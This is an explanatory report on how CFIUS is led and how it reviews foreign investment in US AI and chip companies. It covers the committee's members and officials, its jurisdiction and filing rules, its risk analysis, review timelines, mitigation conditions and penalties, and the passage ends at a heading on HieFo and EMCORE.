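# CFIUS: who leads it and how it reviews foreign investment in AI and chips

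## Who runs CFIUS and who decides

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a body of federal departments and White House offices that examines foreign investment in US businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The Committee looks at takeovers that would bring a US business under foreign control, at certain smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, and at certain purchases of land. It can let a deal go ahead, attach conditions to it, or send it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. CFIUS states in its annual report to Congress for 2025 that it reviews a deal solely to determine the deal's effects on national security and to address any risk that results.

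Presidents have prohibited eleven transactions since 1990, four of which involved semiconductor businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

### The members and their parts in a case

The Committee has nine voting members. Six are the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War), Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. The other three are the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Secretary are nonvoting members, and five White House offices, including the National Security Council, may observe. The Secretary of Agriculture joins only for deals that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the agriculture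 industry. *Lucas Highlights Need to Add Ag Secretary to CFIUS* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Frank Lucas, promotes a bill that would make that seat permanent.

Treasury has a part in every case. Its staff receive the filing, check that it is complete, track the legal deadlines and speak to the companies on the Committee's behalf. Treasury leads each review with a second agency, chosen according to what the US business does. The Department of Justice ordinarily takes that role when the business holds a great deal of sensitive personal data, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's client alert *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Commerce co-leads cases that call on its expertise. It also works on every other filing through a unit called, like Treasury's, the Office of Investment Security, as the International Trade Administration's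 *Office of Investment Security* explains. That unit consults Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, so the Committee can draw on the bureau's knowledge of controlled chips and chipmaking tools.

The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, and the reviewing agencies weigh that analysis along with the weaknesses of the US business and the possible consequences. The Director has no vote, so the intelligence agencies don't take part in the decision itself.

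If the agencies find no unresolved concerns, or if conditions on the deal resolve them, the Committee closes the case and senior officials certify the result. Otherwise, the Committee may refer the deal to the President, unless the companies withdraw their filing and abandon it. The President can block a deal only after finding both that there is credible evidence the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security and that no other law gives adequate authority to address the threat. The President has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

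The agencies settle nearly every case without the President. In 2025 the Committee reviewed 347 filings and the President made two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. In seven cases that year the companies abandoned the deal because the Committee could not resolve its concerns or because they would not accept its terms. Much of the President's influence comes from companies wanting to avoid a presidential decision. A president can also undo an earlier refusal. President Trump reopened the review of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel and reversed President Biden's order prohibiting it.

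Within each agency, career staff usually prepare a recommendation and political appointees approve it. Covington & Burling, a law firm that represents companies before the Committee, says senior officials at some agencies have become more willing to challenge those recommendations. As a result, companies have received late questions and, in some instances, been asked to withdraw and refile when approval had seemed near. This is one firm's experience of a confidential process, but it suggests that agreement among the case officers is a less reliable sign of approval than it used to be.

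Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary in Trump's second administration, is the current chair. The chair decides, in coordination with the Agriculture Secretary, whether a deal involves agriculture enough to bring in the Agriculture Department. Bessent and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins signed a memorandum setting out this arrangement on July 8, 2025. According to Rhodium Group's October 2026 research note, *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Bessent has also played a critical role in shaping AI policy outside the Committee, and that month he proposed wider restrictions on US investment in sensitive technology abroad.

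### From executive order to statute

President Gerald Ford created the Committee in 1975 by Executive Order 11858, which, as amended, still governs how the agencies carry out their work. Congress put the review process in statute in 1988, amid concern over Japanese purchases of US defense-related firms. Its Exon-Florio amendment added Section 721 to the Defense Production Act and gave the President the power to block a foreign takeover. The Committee itself still rested on executive orders, and it often worked in relative obscurity until 2006, when Dubai Ports World, a company from the United Arab Emirates, sought to acquire commercial operations at six US ports. The proposal drew intense scrutiny from Congress and the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act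 of 2007 then gave the Committee its own statutory authority. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended that authority to some non-controlling investments and some real estate.

### The Assistant Secretary for Investment Security

FIRRMA also created the post of Assistant Secretary for Investment Security, the Treasury official who runs the Committee from day to day. Before that, a staff official did the daily work. According to the Treasury Department's 2009 web page *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, a Staff Chairperson received, processed and coordinated notices, and was also director of the department's Office of Investment Security. The Staff Chairperson still exists, but now works under the Assistant Secretary, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms.

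That appointee reports to the Under Secretary for International Affairs, according to *Assistant Secretary for Investment Security*, the Center for Presidential Transition's job description for incoming administrations. In June 2026, the Treasury Department listed Erin Browne as Under Secretary, with Deputy Secretary Francis Brooke and Bessent above her.

The Assistant Secretary has no personal power to approve or forbid an investment, although Treasury's biographies often describe the holder as the person who "leads" the Committee. The holder directs Treasury's staff, sets their priorities, and oversees their inquiries to companies about deals that nobody filed. The Committee decides whether such a deal falls under its jurisdiction and may raise a security concern, and whether to clear a deal or attach conditions. Only the President can prohibit a deal. The Assistant Secretary manages the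 recommendation and, in the words of one official biography, SALT's *Paul Rosen*, "advises the President and the Secretary of the Treasury" about the risks. The position is influential because the holder controls much of what the other agencies see and when they see it.

### Thomas Feddo, 2019 to 2021

Thomas Feddo, the first to hold the post, had been the office's Deputy Assistant Secretary. Before that, he was a partner at the law firm Alston & Bird and assistant director for enforcement at the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US sanctions. LittleSis' *Thomas Feddo* also lists an aerospace engineering degree from the Naval Academy and service as a nuclear submarine officer.

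Feddo's main task was to implement FIRRMA. During his tenure, Treasury issued the regulations that carry out most of the law, and they took effect in February 2020. President Trump prohibited two acquisitions that year, the Chinese purchase of the hotel software firm StayNTouch and ByteDance's earlier purchase of Musical.ly, the app that became part of TikTok. Feddo left with the administration, and the Treasury Department's *Officials* list showed the post as vacant on January 21, 2021.

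### Paul Rosen, 2022 to 2024

The Senate confirmed Paul Rosen on May 23, 2022, sixteen months after Feddo left. Rosen was a partner at Crowell & Moring, where he helped lead the national security practice, and had earlier been chief of staff to the Secretary of Homeland Security and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Reorg reported that at his confirmation hearing he called the Committee and its career staff a "critical gatekeeper" against malign investment and promised to keep the country open to other investors. Senators asked him few contentious questions.

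In office, Rosen spent much of his effort on what happens after a deal closes. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that later hired him, credits him with a leading role in building up the Committee's compliance and enforcement work and in drafting the new outbound investment program, which covers American investment in sensitive technology abroad. An employer's announcement is likely to be flattering, but these priorities match what Rosen said at the time. ExecutiveGov reported that in September 2023 he spoke of more outreach to industry and allies and of the coming outbound rules for AI, quantum technology and semiconductors.

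### The vacancy of 2025

Rosen left in December 2024, and the post had no confirmed holder for about a year. Trump sent Chris Pilkerton's nomination to the Senate on June 2, 2025. Pilkerton was acting general counsel of the Treasury, although the headline of Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Taps Acting Treasury Official to Lead CFIUS* (2025) could suggest he was acting head of investment security.

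Treasury does not appear to have publicly named an acting Assistant Secretary during that year. Deputy Secretary Michael Faulkender spoke for the program in April 2025 at the American Conference Institute's annual gathering of CFIUS practitioners. *Deputy Treasury Secretary Provides Key Insights Into CFIUS and Outbound Policy Direction* (Barker, Carnegie and colleagues, 2025) describes the speech. Rosen, by then a lawyer in private practice, co-wrote it. A November 21 list of senior Treasury executives in the Federal Register (2025) includes Andrew Fair, a former Staff Chairperson, as Deputy Assistant Secretary for investment security operations and Alexandra Yestrumskas as Deputy Assistant Secretary for investment security. The same list still has Pilkerton in the general counsel's office. The two deputies most likely kept the cases moving while more senior officials handled policy, but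 neither deputy's title amounts to a formal acting appointment.

### Chris Pilkerton, since December 2025

The Senate confirmed Pilkerton in December 2025. He began his career as a prosecutor in Manhattan and worked as an enforcement lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission. During the first Trump administration he was general counsel and acting head of the Small Business Administration. His official CFIUS biography, *Assistant Secretary for Investment Security Chris Pilkerton*, also lists financial services posts, university teaching, and certificates in artificial intelligence and data analytics.

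He set out his plans to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026, at Treasury's annual hearing on the Committee. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026) lists five goals:

- keep national security as the core mission;
- make the process more efficient, chiefly through a Known Investor Program that collects information from repeat or trusted investors before they have a deal to file;
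- find more of the deals that parties did not file, since conditions are harder to impose after closing;
- double the size of the research team, with doctoral-level experts in fields that include AI and semiconductors;
- work with allied governments on their own screening systems, and with US state officials.

Lawmakers from both parties pressed him on China. Several also worried that presidents were using the Committee for political ends, citing Nippon Steel and TikTok. They disagreed about which administration was to blame.

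Three months later, Pilkerton (2026) gave much the same list in *Assistant Secretary Chris Pilkerton's Remarks at ACI CFIUS Conference*, but put more weight on business. He made "customer service" a goal in its own right and offered to help companies find secure suppliers in the United States. He also warned that the Committee was prepared to act against parties that skip a mandatory filing, and added the outbound program to his priorities. He described the basic task much as his predecessor had, also calling the agencies "gatekeepers".

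The work on customer service has produced visible results. Treasury opened a redesigned CFIUS website on July 29, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*. Treasury says the site includes a table of common security risks, examples of conditions the Committee may impose to address them, and advice on avoiding delays. Covington & Burling also found the leadership more willing to meet companies and comment on a deal before a formal review begins. But the firm found that joining the pilot of the Known Investor Program takes considerable time and information, and by August 2026 its lawyers had not seen the pilot make reviews faster or more predictable for participants.

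Pilkerton still held the post in September 2026, when the law firm HSF Kramer referred to him as the Committee's head. The blank entry for "Assistant Secretary" on the official staff list is not evidence that he has left, because it was already blank in July, when he was certainly in office.

### The Office of Investment Security

The Assistant Secretary's staff make up Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which has six component offices. Five serve the Committee and the sixth runs the outbound program. CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure* lists the offices and their directors.

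| Office | Director | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews & Investigations | Joseph Pauloski | Handles every filing, acts for Treasury as a lead agency and coordinates the other agencies |
| Non-Notified Detection & Response | Kyle Hathaway | Looks for deals that parties did not file, including those that they had a duty to file |
| Compliance & Enforcement | Joseph Kniaz | Checks that companies keep to the conditions on their deals and investigates breaches |
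| Policy & International Relations | Meena Sharma | Writes regulations and deals with Congress, the states, allies and business |
| Research & Analysis | Winnie Tsang | Gives scientific and technical advice on both inbound and outbound investment |
| Global Transactions | David Shogren | Administers the outbound program for AI, quantum technology and semiconductors |

In 2025, before Pilkerton's confirmation, Treasury set up Research & Analysis, an in-house branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists. Its staff also run the Investment Security Technology Initiative, through which Treasury consults experts in government, universities and industry about emerging technologies.

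For AI and chip companies, this may be the office's most important change. A reviewer who understands a chip design can ask what it would let a buyer do and test a company's claim that a proposed safeguard would keep the design from the buyer. HSF Kramer expects more searching technical questions in semiconductor and AI cases, and thinks the branch may also influence the conditions the Committee writes. The branch is still new, though, and its growth depends on recruiting specialists at a time when Covington & Burling reports a loss of experienced career staff across the agencies.

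## Which AI and chip investments CFIUS can review

The Committee can review a deal only if it is a covered transaction under the law. For an AI or chip company, that depends on who the investor is, what rights the investor gets, and what the company makes or holds. The size of the stake doesn't reliably indicate whether a deal is covered. A foreign investor with 7% of the shares can meet the legal definition of control, while the Committee may be unable to review a 20% stake.

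Until 2018 the Committee could review only deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, and filing was voluntary. FIRRMA let it also review certain non-controlling investments and land purchases. The law also introduced a short filing called a declaration and made filing compulsory for some deals. According to the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the Committee can also review changes in an existing investor's rights, so an investor that has held a small stake for years can come under review if it negotiates for more power.

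### Who counts as a foreign person

Foreign persons include foreign citizens, governments and companies, as well as any American company or fund that one of them controls. Even a fund registered in Delaware can be a foreign person.

*Control*, a section of the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the example of a fund set up as a partnership, in which two investors hold 49% each and a general partner holds 2%. If the general partner alone makes the important decisions, it alone controls the fund. If the two investors can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, they control it too. An American-managed fund would therefore count as a foreign person if a foreign investor had those rights.

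FIRRMA also allowed for lighter treatment of some close allies. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the rules may not apply to investors with ties to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Those who qualify as "excepted investors" can buy a non-controlling stake in a sensitive business without coming under the Committee's jurisdiction, but the Committee can still review their takeovers.

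### Control without a majority

Control means the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor ever uses it. The eCFR text lists such matters as selling the main assets, closing a research facility, approving the budget, appointing senior managers, and setting the policy on proprietary technical information. Its examples show how little stock an investor may need:

- A private equity fund with 7% of the shares has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts.
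- An investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other important matters.
- An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.

Those standard protections include the right to block a sale of the whole company and the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution. Several small investors can also jointly control a company if they agree, even informally, to vote together.

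The control test applies to every kind of US business, so the Committee can review a foreign takeover of any American AI company, whatever its software does. It can also review some purchases of a company's assets. In one example reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations, the Committee can review a foreign company's purchase of assets that an American firm runs as a business and that the buyer plans to use abroad.

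### Smaller stakes in sensitive businesses

If the investor doesn't gain control, the Committee can review the deal only when the target is a TID (technology, infrastructure and data) US business. Under the definition reproduced on FindLaw, a business qualifies if it designs, makes, tests or develops a critical technology, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or collects or maintains sensitive personal data of US citizens. Using advanced chips does not by itself make a company a TID US business.

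The investor must also gain at least one of three things, which FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out:

- access to material nonpublic technical information held by the business;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to it, or the right to attend as an observer;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or personal data.

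The regulations use the term "covered investment" for a non-controlling stake that the Committee can review. The definition has no minimum percentage, so a 1% investor with an observer seat at a chip designer has made a covered investment.

Ordinary progress reports need not count as technical information. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a company that tells an investor it has finished a demonstration prototype but shares no technical details. That notice alone does not bring the investment under review, though sharing a set of chip design files almost certainly would.

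### Why chip designers and AI software companies differ

The definition in the eCFR's *Critical technologies* relies on other laws rather than a list drawn up by the Committee. It covers the list of military goods, nuclear technology and dangerous biological agents controlled under other laws, and much of the Commerce Department's export control list. The items included from the Commerce list are those controlled under international agreements or for certain other reasons, including regional stability.

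Commerce controls advanced AI chips partly for regional stability reasons, so a startup that designs them is a TID US business even if it has no factory and no sales.

AI model weights, however, lost their export classification when the government rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and it required export licenses for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it on the books until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced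 Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

As a result, developing a powerful AI model does not by itself make a company a TID US business. The company may still qualify if, for example, it designs its own chips, writes software for a military customer, or holds sensitive personal data, as the operator of a popular chatbot could. If it does not qualify, the Committee has no power to review a foreign investor's acquisition of a minority stake and a board seat.

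### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* contains two tests, and if a deal meets either one, the parties must file a declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before closing.

One test applies when a foreign person acquires at least 25% of the voting interest in a TID US business and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the voting interest in that foreign person. Under the eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a parent's interest in its subsidiary counts as 100% when calculating indirect holdings. If a government owns 75% of a holding company that owns 51% of the buyer, the holding company is the buyer's parent, so the government's share of the buyer is 75%. If the holding company owned 49% and was not a parent, the government's share would be 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, and the test would not apply.

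For an investment fund run by a general partner, the 49% threshold applies to the government's share of the general partner. A state investor could therefore supply nearly all of the fund's money without meeting the threshold, if someone else owned and ran the general partner.

The other test requires a filing if the US business would need government authorization to export its critical technology to the investor, or to anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor. It applies to a stake of any size, as long as CFIUS can review the deal. The investor's country is the one where it has its principal place of business. A Japanese buyer with a Chinese national as a 25% shareholder would have to file if the technology needed a license for China, even if it needed none for Japan.

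In deciding whether they have to file, the parties must ignore most of the exceptions that would let them export without a license. A few exceptions do count, including one for encryption products, so some ordinary software companies don't have to file. If the government first lists a product as a critical technology after the parties have signed a binding agreement, the listing does not create a duty to file.

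This license test replaced an older one in 2020. Until then, the duty to file depended on whether the US business belonged to a listed industry, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings*. Two examples printed with the current regulation still refer to that list and are misleading guides to the present rule.

For chip companies, the license test changes whenever Commerce changes its export rules. The November 2026 rule requires licenses to send advanced chips and related technology to three groups of countries, one of which includes China. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert chips. An investor from Singapore may therefore have to file with CFIUS for a deal in December 2026 that it could have closed without filing in October.

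### One deal, changed one fact at a time

Suppose a venture fund based in Singapore agrees to buy 8% of a California startup that designs advanced AI chips. The fund will have an observer seat on the board but no special vetoes. The seat makes this a covered investment even though the fund does not gain control. The parties must file with CFIUS because the startup would need a license to send its chip technology to Singapore.

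| Change to the deal | Can the Committee review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes, under the license test |
| The fund gets no seat, technical information or say in decisions | No | No |
| A foreign government owns 60% of the fund's manager | Yes | Yes, but still only under the license test |
| The product is on no control list, and the startup has no sensitive data or infrastructure role | No | No |
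| The fund is based in Japan | Yes | Probably not |
| The fund can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Yes, as a control transaction | Yes |

The fund's government ownership does not affect the duty to file here because an 8% stake is well below the 25% threshold. It would matter if the fund bought 30% of a company that held Americans' health records but made nothing on a control list, because the government test would apply even though the license test would not.

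The Committee can review some deals that the parties have no duty to file. It could review the Japanese fund's investment because the startup is still a TID US business, but the parties would have to file only if the startup also had technology that needed a license for export to Japan.

### Rain AI and Cerebras

The Committee has reviewed Gulf investors' minority stakes in two AI chip startups. In one case, Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a California company also backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had compelled Prosperity7 to sell its shares after a Committee review. The Congressional Research Service does not include the deal in its list of presidential prohibitions, so the fund evidently gave up its stake without a presidential order, more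 than a year after investing.

The Committee also reviewed an investment by G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi, in Cerebras, which makes exceptionally large AI chips. In September 2024, Cerebras disclosed in the prospectus for its planned stock listing that G42 had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. The two companies filed a notice with the Committee. They then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that the Committee no longer had jurisdiction. The matter remained open until March 2025, when Cerebras announced that the Committee had cleared the investment.

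The companies' argument was reasonable but incomplete. Giving up votes makes control less likely, but the test for smaller stakes depends on access to information, access to the board and involvement in decisions, and an investor with non-voting shares can still have any of these. When the investor is also the main customer, the Committee has good reason to ask what the commercial contracts give it.

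### Declaration, notice or no filing

A declaration is the quickest way to get an answer. CFIUS must respond within 30 days of accepting it, and in 2025 acceptance took about a week on average. CFIUS assessed 140 declarations that year, including 51 that the parties identified as mandatory. It cleared 92 (66%) and asked for a full notice in 36 cases (26%). In another 11, it told the parties that it could not reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. One declaration was withdrawn.

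After an inconclusive answer, the parties may close the deal, even if filing was mandatory, but they do not get the safe harbor that protects a cleared deal from a second review.

Declarations became a less certain route to clearance in 2025, as the Committee asked for a notice more often. In 2024, it had cleared 78% of declarations and asked for a notice in only 15% of cases, according to Covington. The firm thinks the strain of the government shutdown probably contributed to the change. It also takes the rise in requests for notices as a sign that the administration's welcome to foreign investors has not greatly changed the Committee's threshold for closer review. Companies with a complicated chip deal now have more reason to begin with a notice, because if they file a declaration and the Committee then asks for a notice, they have lost a month and still face the longer process.

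A notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, a further 15 days. CFIUS opened investigations in 114 of the 207 notice cases in 2025. The parties withdrew 61 notices and filed again in 51 of those cases, which starts a new 45-day review. A deal that raises real concerns is therefore likely to take longer than the nominal limit of about three months.

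Parties with no duty to file can close the deal without filing. They save time and legal costs but get no safe harbor, so the Committee can review the deal at any point afterward. The Committee found HieFo's purchase of chip assets from EMCORE after the deal had closed, and President Trump ordered the purchase undone in 2026.

The Committee looks for unfiled deals in news reports, commercial databases, classified reporting, tips and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible unfiled transactions, examined 90 and opened official inquiries into 62. It asked for a filing in nine, about one in seven of those inquiries. In two other cases the parties filed after the Committee contacted them but before it formally asked. The thousands include many deals of no interest to the Committee, so comparing the 62 inquiries with that total understates the chance of an inquiry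 into a deal that does interest it.

Investors from allied countries also receive these inquiries. Covington has found that an informal conversation can sometimes answer the agencies' questions without a filing. Skipping a mandatory filing, however, breaks the law. CFIUS formally found two such violations in 2025 and was still investigating others.

### What escapes review

The largest gap in what CFIUS can review is greenfield investment, in which a foreign company starts a new operation rather than buying an existing US business. A foreign company that opens a chip design office or builds a data center in Texas may hire American engineers and learn from them without any review of the investment.

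Under FIRRMA, the Committee can still review such a project if it is on certain land near military sites, ports or airports. But in 2022, Treasury decided that the Committee could not review a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added bases to its list of covered military sites, according to the Congressional Research Service.

CFIUS also cannot review truly passive stakes. CustomsMobile gives the example of a foreign company that buys 7% of a TID US business on the open market only for a financial return. The control rules exempt a holding of 10% or less only if the investor's purpose and conduct are passive. In another CustomsMobile example, an investor's stake is no longer passive because the investor negotiates the right to appoint a director.

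Foreign money can also reach a chip startup through an American venture fund. Under the eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign investor can sit on the fund's advisory board without making a covered investment if the fund's manager is American and the investor has no control over the manager's decisions and no access to the startup's technical information. The Committee can't easily see whether the manager keeps that information from its investors.

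The Trump administration has proposed closing some of these gaps. In February 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025) promised to strengthen the Committee's authority over greenfield investment. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, more cautiously proposes working with Congress to "monitor" certain especially high-risk greenfield investments. This could mean only collecting information about them.

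The strategy also proposes expanding the Committee's jurisdiction over critical technology and sharing more information across the government about unfiled deals. Agencies can begin sharing information now, but a general power over greenfield projects would need legislation. The strategy does not name the technologies it would add. If advanced AI models were among them, the Committee could review a foreign investor's board seat at a model developer even if the developer had no controlled chips or sensitive data.

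## How CFIUS judges a deal and what it can order

The Committee cannot attach conditions to a deal, or send it to the President, just because the buyer is foreign or the technology is advanced. It must first analyze the risk to national security, using credible evidence. CFIUS divides that analysis into three parts:

- Threat is the foreign investor's intent and ability to harm US national security.
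- Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm.
- Consequence is the effect on national security if the investor exploited the vulnerability.

A dangerous buyer may pose little risk if the company has nothing worth exploiting. The Committee must also conclude that other laws don't deal adequately with the risk. Export controls, for example, may stop a new owner from sending a chip design abroad, but not from closing the American factory that makes the chip.

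Section 721 lists factors for the Committee to weigh, including US technological leadership and the production needed for defense. Presidents have added others, as President Biden did in Executive Order 14083. According to Covington, the national security science and technology strategy of August 2026 directs the Committee to consider whether a technology is available abroad and whether a deal would improve American innovation or resilience. Companies can therefore argue both that a deal's risks are small and that it would benefit national security.

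### The eight types of risk

Treasury published a Risk Matrix on July 29, 2026, according to Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues' *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026). The matrix applies the three-part analysis to eight common types of risk.

| Type of risk | What makes the US business vulnerable | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | It owns, operates or services vital systems | Damage to those systems or disruption of them |
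| Cybersecurity | It protects sensitive organizations, or its own defenses are weak | Foreign actors introduce or exploit security flaws |
| Information security | It holds sensitive operational or technical data | Foreign actors obtain and use the data |
| Personal data security | It holds sensitive personal data | Foreign actors obtain and use the data |
| Product integrity | It supplies products for critical security missions | The products get worse or stop working |
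| Proximity | It is near a government site | Foreign actors exploit the location |
| Supply assurance | It supplies products or services for critical security missions | The government loses access to them |
| Technology transfer | It owns or develops sensitive technology or know-how | The technology reaches foreign actors who pose a threat |

The matrix has no scores or weights, so companies can't use it to calculate how the Committee will decide. CFIUS also warns that it may demand conditions other than the samples in the matrix, or recommend that the President prohibit the deal.

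Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American firm that is the U.S. military's only qualified supplier of certain specialized radar chips. To assess the risk of technology transfer, the Committee would ask whether the buyer might pass the firm's know-how to a hostile government. The buyer's research partnerships with the Chinese military would be evidence of a threat. The vulnerability would be the firm's design files, manufacturing methods and experienced engineers. The consequence depends on what a foreign military could do with them, and it is smaller if other countries already make equivalent chips.

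To assess supply assurance, the Committee would ask whether the buyer might stop making the chips or favor other customers. The matrix covers any action that could reduce supply, even if the buyer means no harm. A buyer from a close ally could therefore concern the Committee if it might drop a small military product line to save money.

The two risks need different remedies. Limiting the buyer's access can protect the technology, but it won't keep the factory open. To reduce the risk of a closure, the Committee would want the buyer to promise continued supply for a set period and to warn the government before making changes.

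Such a promise may no longer be enough. Covington reports that the agencies are debating whether any foreign company should be able to buy the sole source, or the only qualified source, of a part for an important weapons program. Some officials think these purchases conflict with the administration's effort to rebuild American industry. Buyers from allied countries could have more trouble as a result, even though the administration generally welcomes their investment.

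### From filing to decision

The legal deadlines start when the Committee accepts a notice. Companies can send a draft first. In 2025, staff took an average of about five business days to comment on a draft and about three to accept the formal notice.

If the deal involves critical infrastructure or a buyer controlled by a foreign government, the Committee must follow the 45-day review with an investigation unless it determines that the deal will not impair national security. The review, a 45-day investigation, a single 15-day extension and the President's 15 days to decide add up to at most 120 days.

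In 2025 the Committee used the extension for eight notices, compared with two in 2024 and one in 2023, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). Cases that closed during an investigation took a median of 91 days, so the Committee commonly uses all of the ordinary 90 days. The total can exceed 90 because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day.

Companies can withdraw and refile a case with the Committee's approval, which can extend it well past 120 days. They sometimes do this because they have changed the deal. More often, according to CFIUS, the Committee has told them that the deal poses a risk, and they want more time to consider the Committee's conditions. Refiling can also help the Committee, which might otherwise have to refer a deal to the President while negotiations were still making progress.

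In 2025, companies withdrew 28% of notices after an investigation had begun, up from 23% in 2024 but below 2022's 30%.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Section 721 stops the Committee's deadlines when government funding lapses. That happened three times:

- from October 1 to November 12, 2025, for the whole government;
- from January 31 to February 3, 2026, for some agencies, including Treasury;
- from February 14 to April 30, 2026, for parts of the Department of Homeland Security.

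The third lapse stopped the deadlines for every case, although it affected only one member of the Committee. A notice accepted in late November 2025 would normally have reached its 90th day in late February 2026, but the two later lapses delayed that to mid-May. The Committee's published averages leave out the days when deadlines were stopped, so they understate how long companies waited.

The three lapses stopped deadlines for more than 120 days in total, but only 43 of those days fell in 2025. Covington mistakenly places the whole total in 2025.

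The lapses also left a backlog. Covington found that the Committee still handled easier cases on time in 2026 but was slower with complicated ones, especially those that needed conditions. The firm also blames the delays on the loss of experienced staff and the growing number of other security programs the same officials run, including controls on outbound investment and on foreign technology in cars. It has seen proposals for conditions that are less well developed and so take longer to negotiate.

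### What happened to the 207 notices

The table gives the main outcomes for notices filed in 2025. The categories overlap, since an investigated notice may also have ended in withdrawal or led to conditions.

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---:|
| The Committee opened an investigation | 114 |
| The companies withdrew and filed again | 51 |
| The companies withdrew and abandoned the deal | 10 |
| The Committee adopted some form of mitigation | 25 |
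| The President ordered the buyer to divest | 2 |

Three of the ten abandoned deals failed for commercial reasons, and the rest over security concerns.

These figures count notices, and one deal can produce several. Companies refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices before the end of the year, so the 207 notices represent about 170 deals.

Sources give mitigation rates of both 8% and 12% for 2025 because they count different things. The Committee's 12% covers all 25 notices with any protective measure, including temporary safeguards during a review and conditions that applied only until the companies had finished abandoning a deal. Covington's 8% matches the 17 notices that led to mitigation agreements, 15 for deals the Committee cleared and two for deals the companies abandoned. The best measure of how often the Committee clears a deal with an agreement is 15 of 207 notices (7%), or about 9%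 of the roughly 170 deals.

Covington puts the rate at 15% in both 2022 and 2023, so agreements have become less common. The Justice Department imposed conditions in only 14% of the cases it led in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington attributes this partly to a more relaxed approach to companies that hold personal data when no party to the deal has close ties to China or another country of concern.

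### Conditions, monitoring and fines

Conditions must be likely to work, and the government must be able to check and enforce them. For an AI or chip company, an agreement might require it to:

- keep certain designs, source code or technical information from the foreign investor;
- separate its computer networks from the investor's and restrict visits to its laboratories;
- keep certain equipment and operations in the United States;
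- appoint a security officer or director whom the government has approved;
- get the government's approval before the investor increases its stake or gains new rights.

The Committee can give the companies as little as three business days to respond to its proposed terms, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. If they miss the deadline, it can reject their notice. Companies therefore need to decide early which terms they could accept and how they would carry them out.

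Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. They can require regular reports and outside audits, inspect premises, and interview staff. At the end of 2025 the Committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It ended 23 that year, more than the number of new agreements for cleared deals.

Agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. Covington thinks staff losses, other duties and early limits on travel are more likely explanations than a loss of interest in enforcement. With fewer visits, agencies have fewer chances to catch a company that reports full compliance but shares restricted technology.

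Treasury raised the maximum fines in December 2024. The maximum for a material false statement or omission is now $5 million per violation, up from $250,000. The maximum for skipping a mandatory filing is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For breaking an agreement made since the change, it is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the violator's interest in the US business.

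Many breaches lead to no fine, because the agencies first try to get the company to correct the problem. The parties can also lose their safe harbor if a breach is serious.

### HieFo and EMCORE

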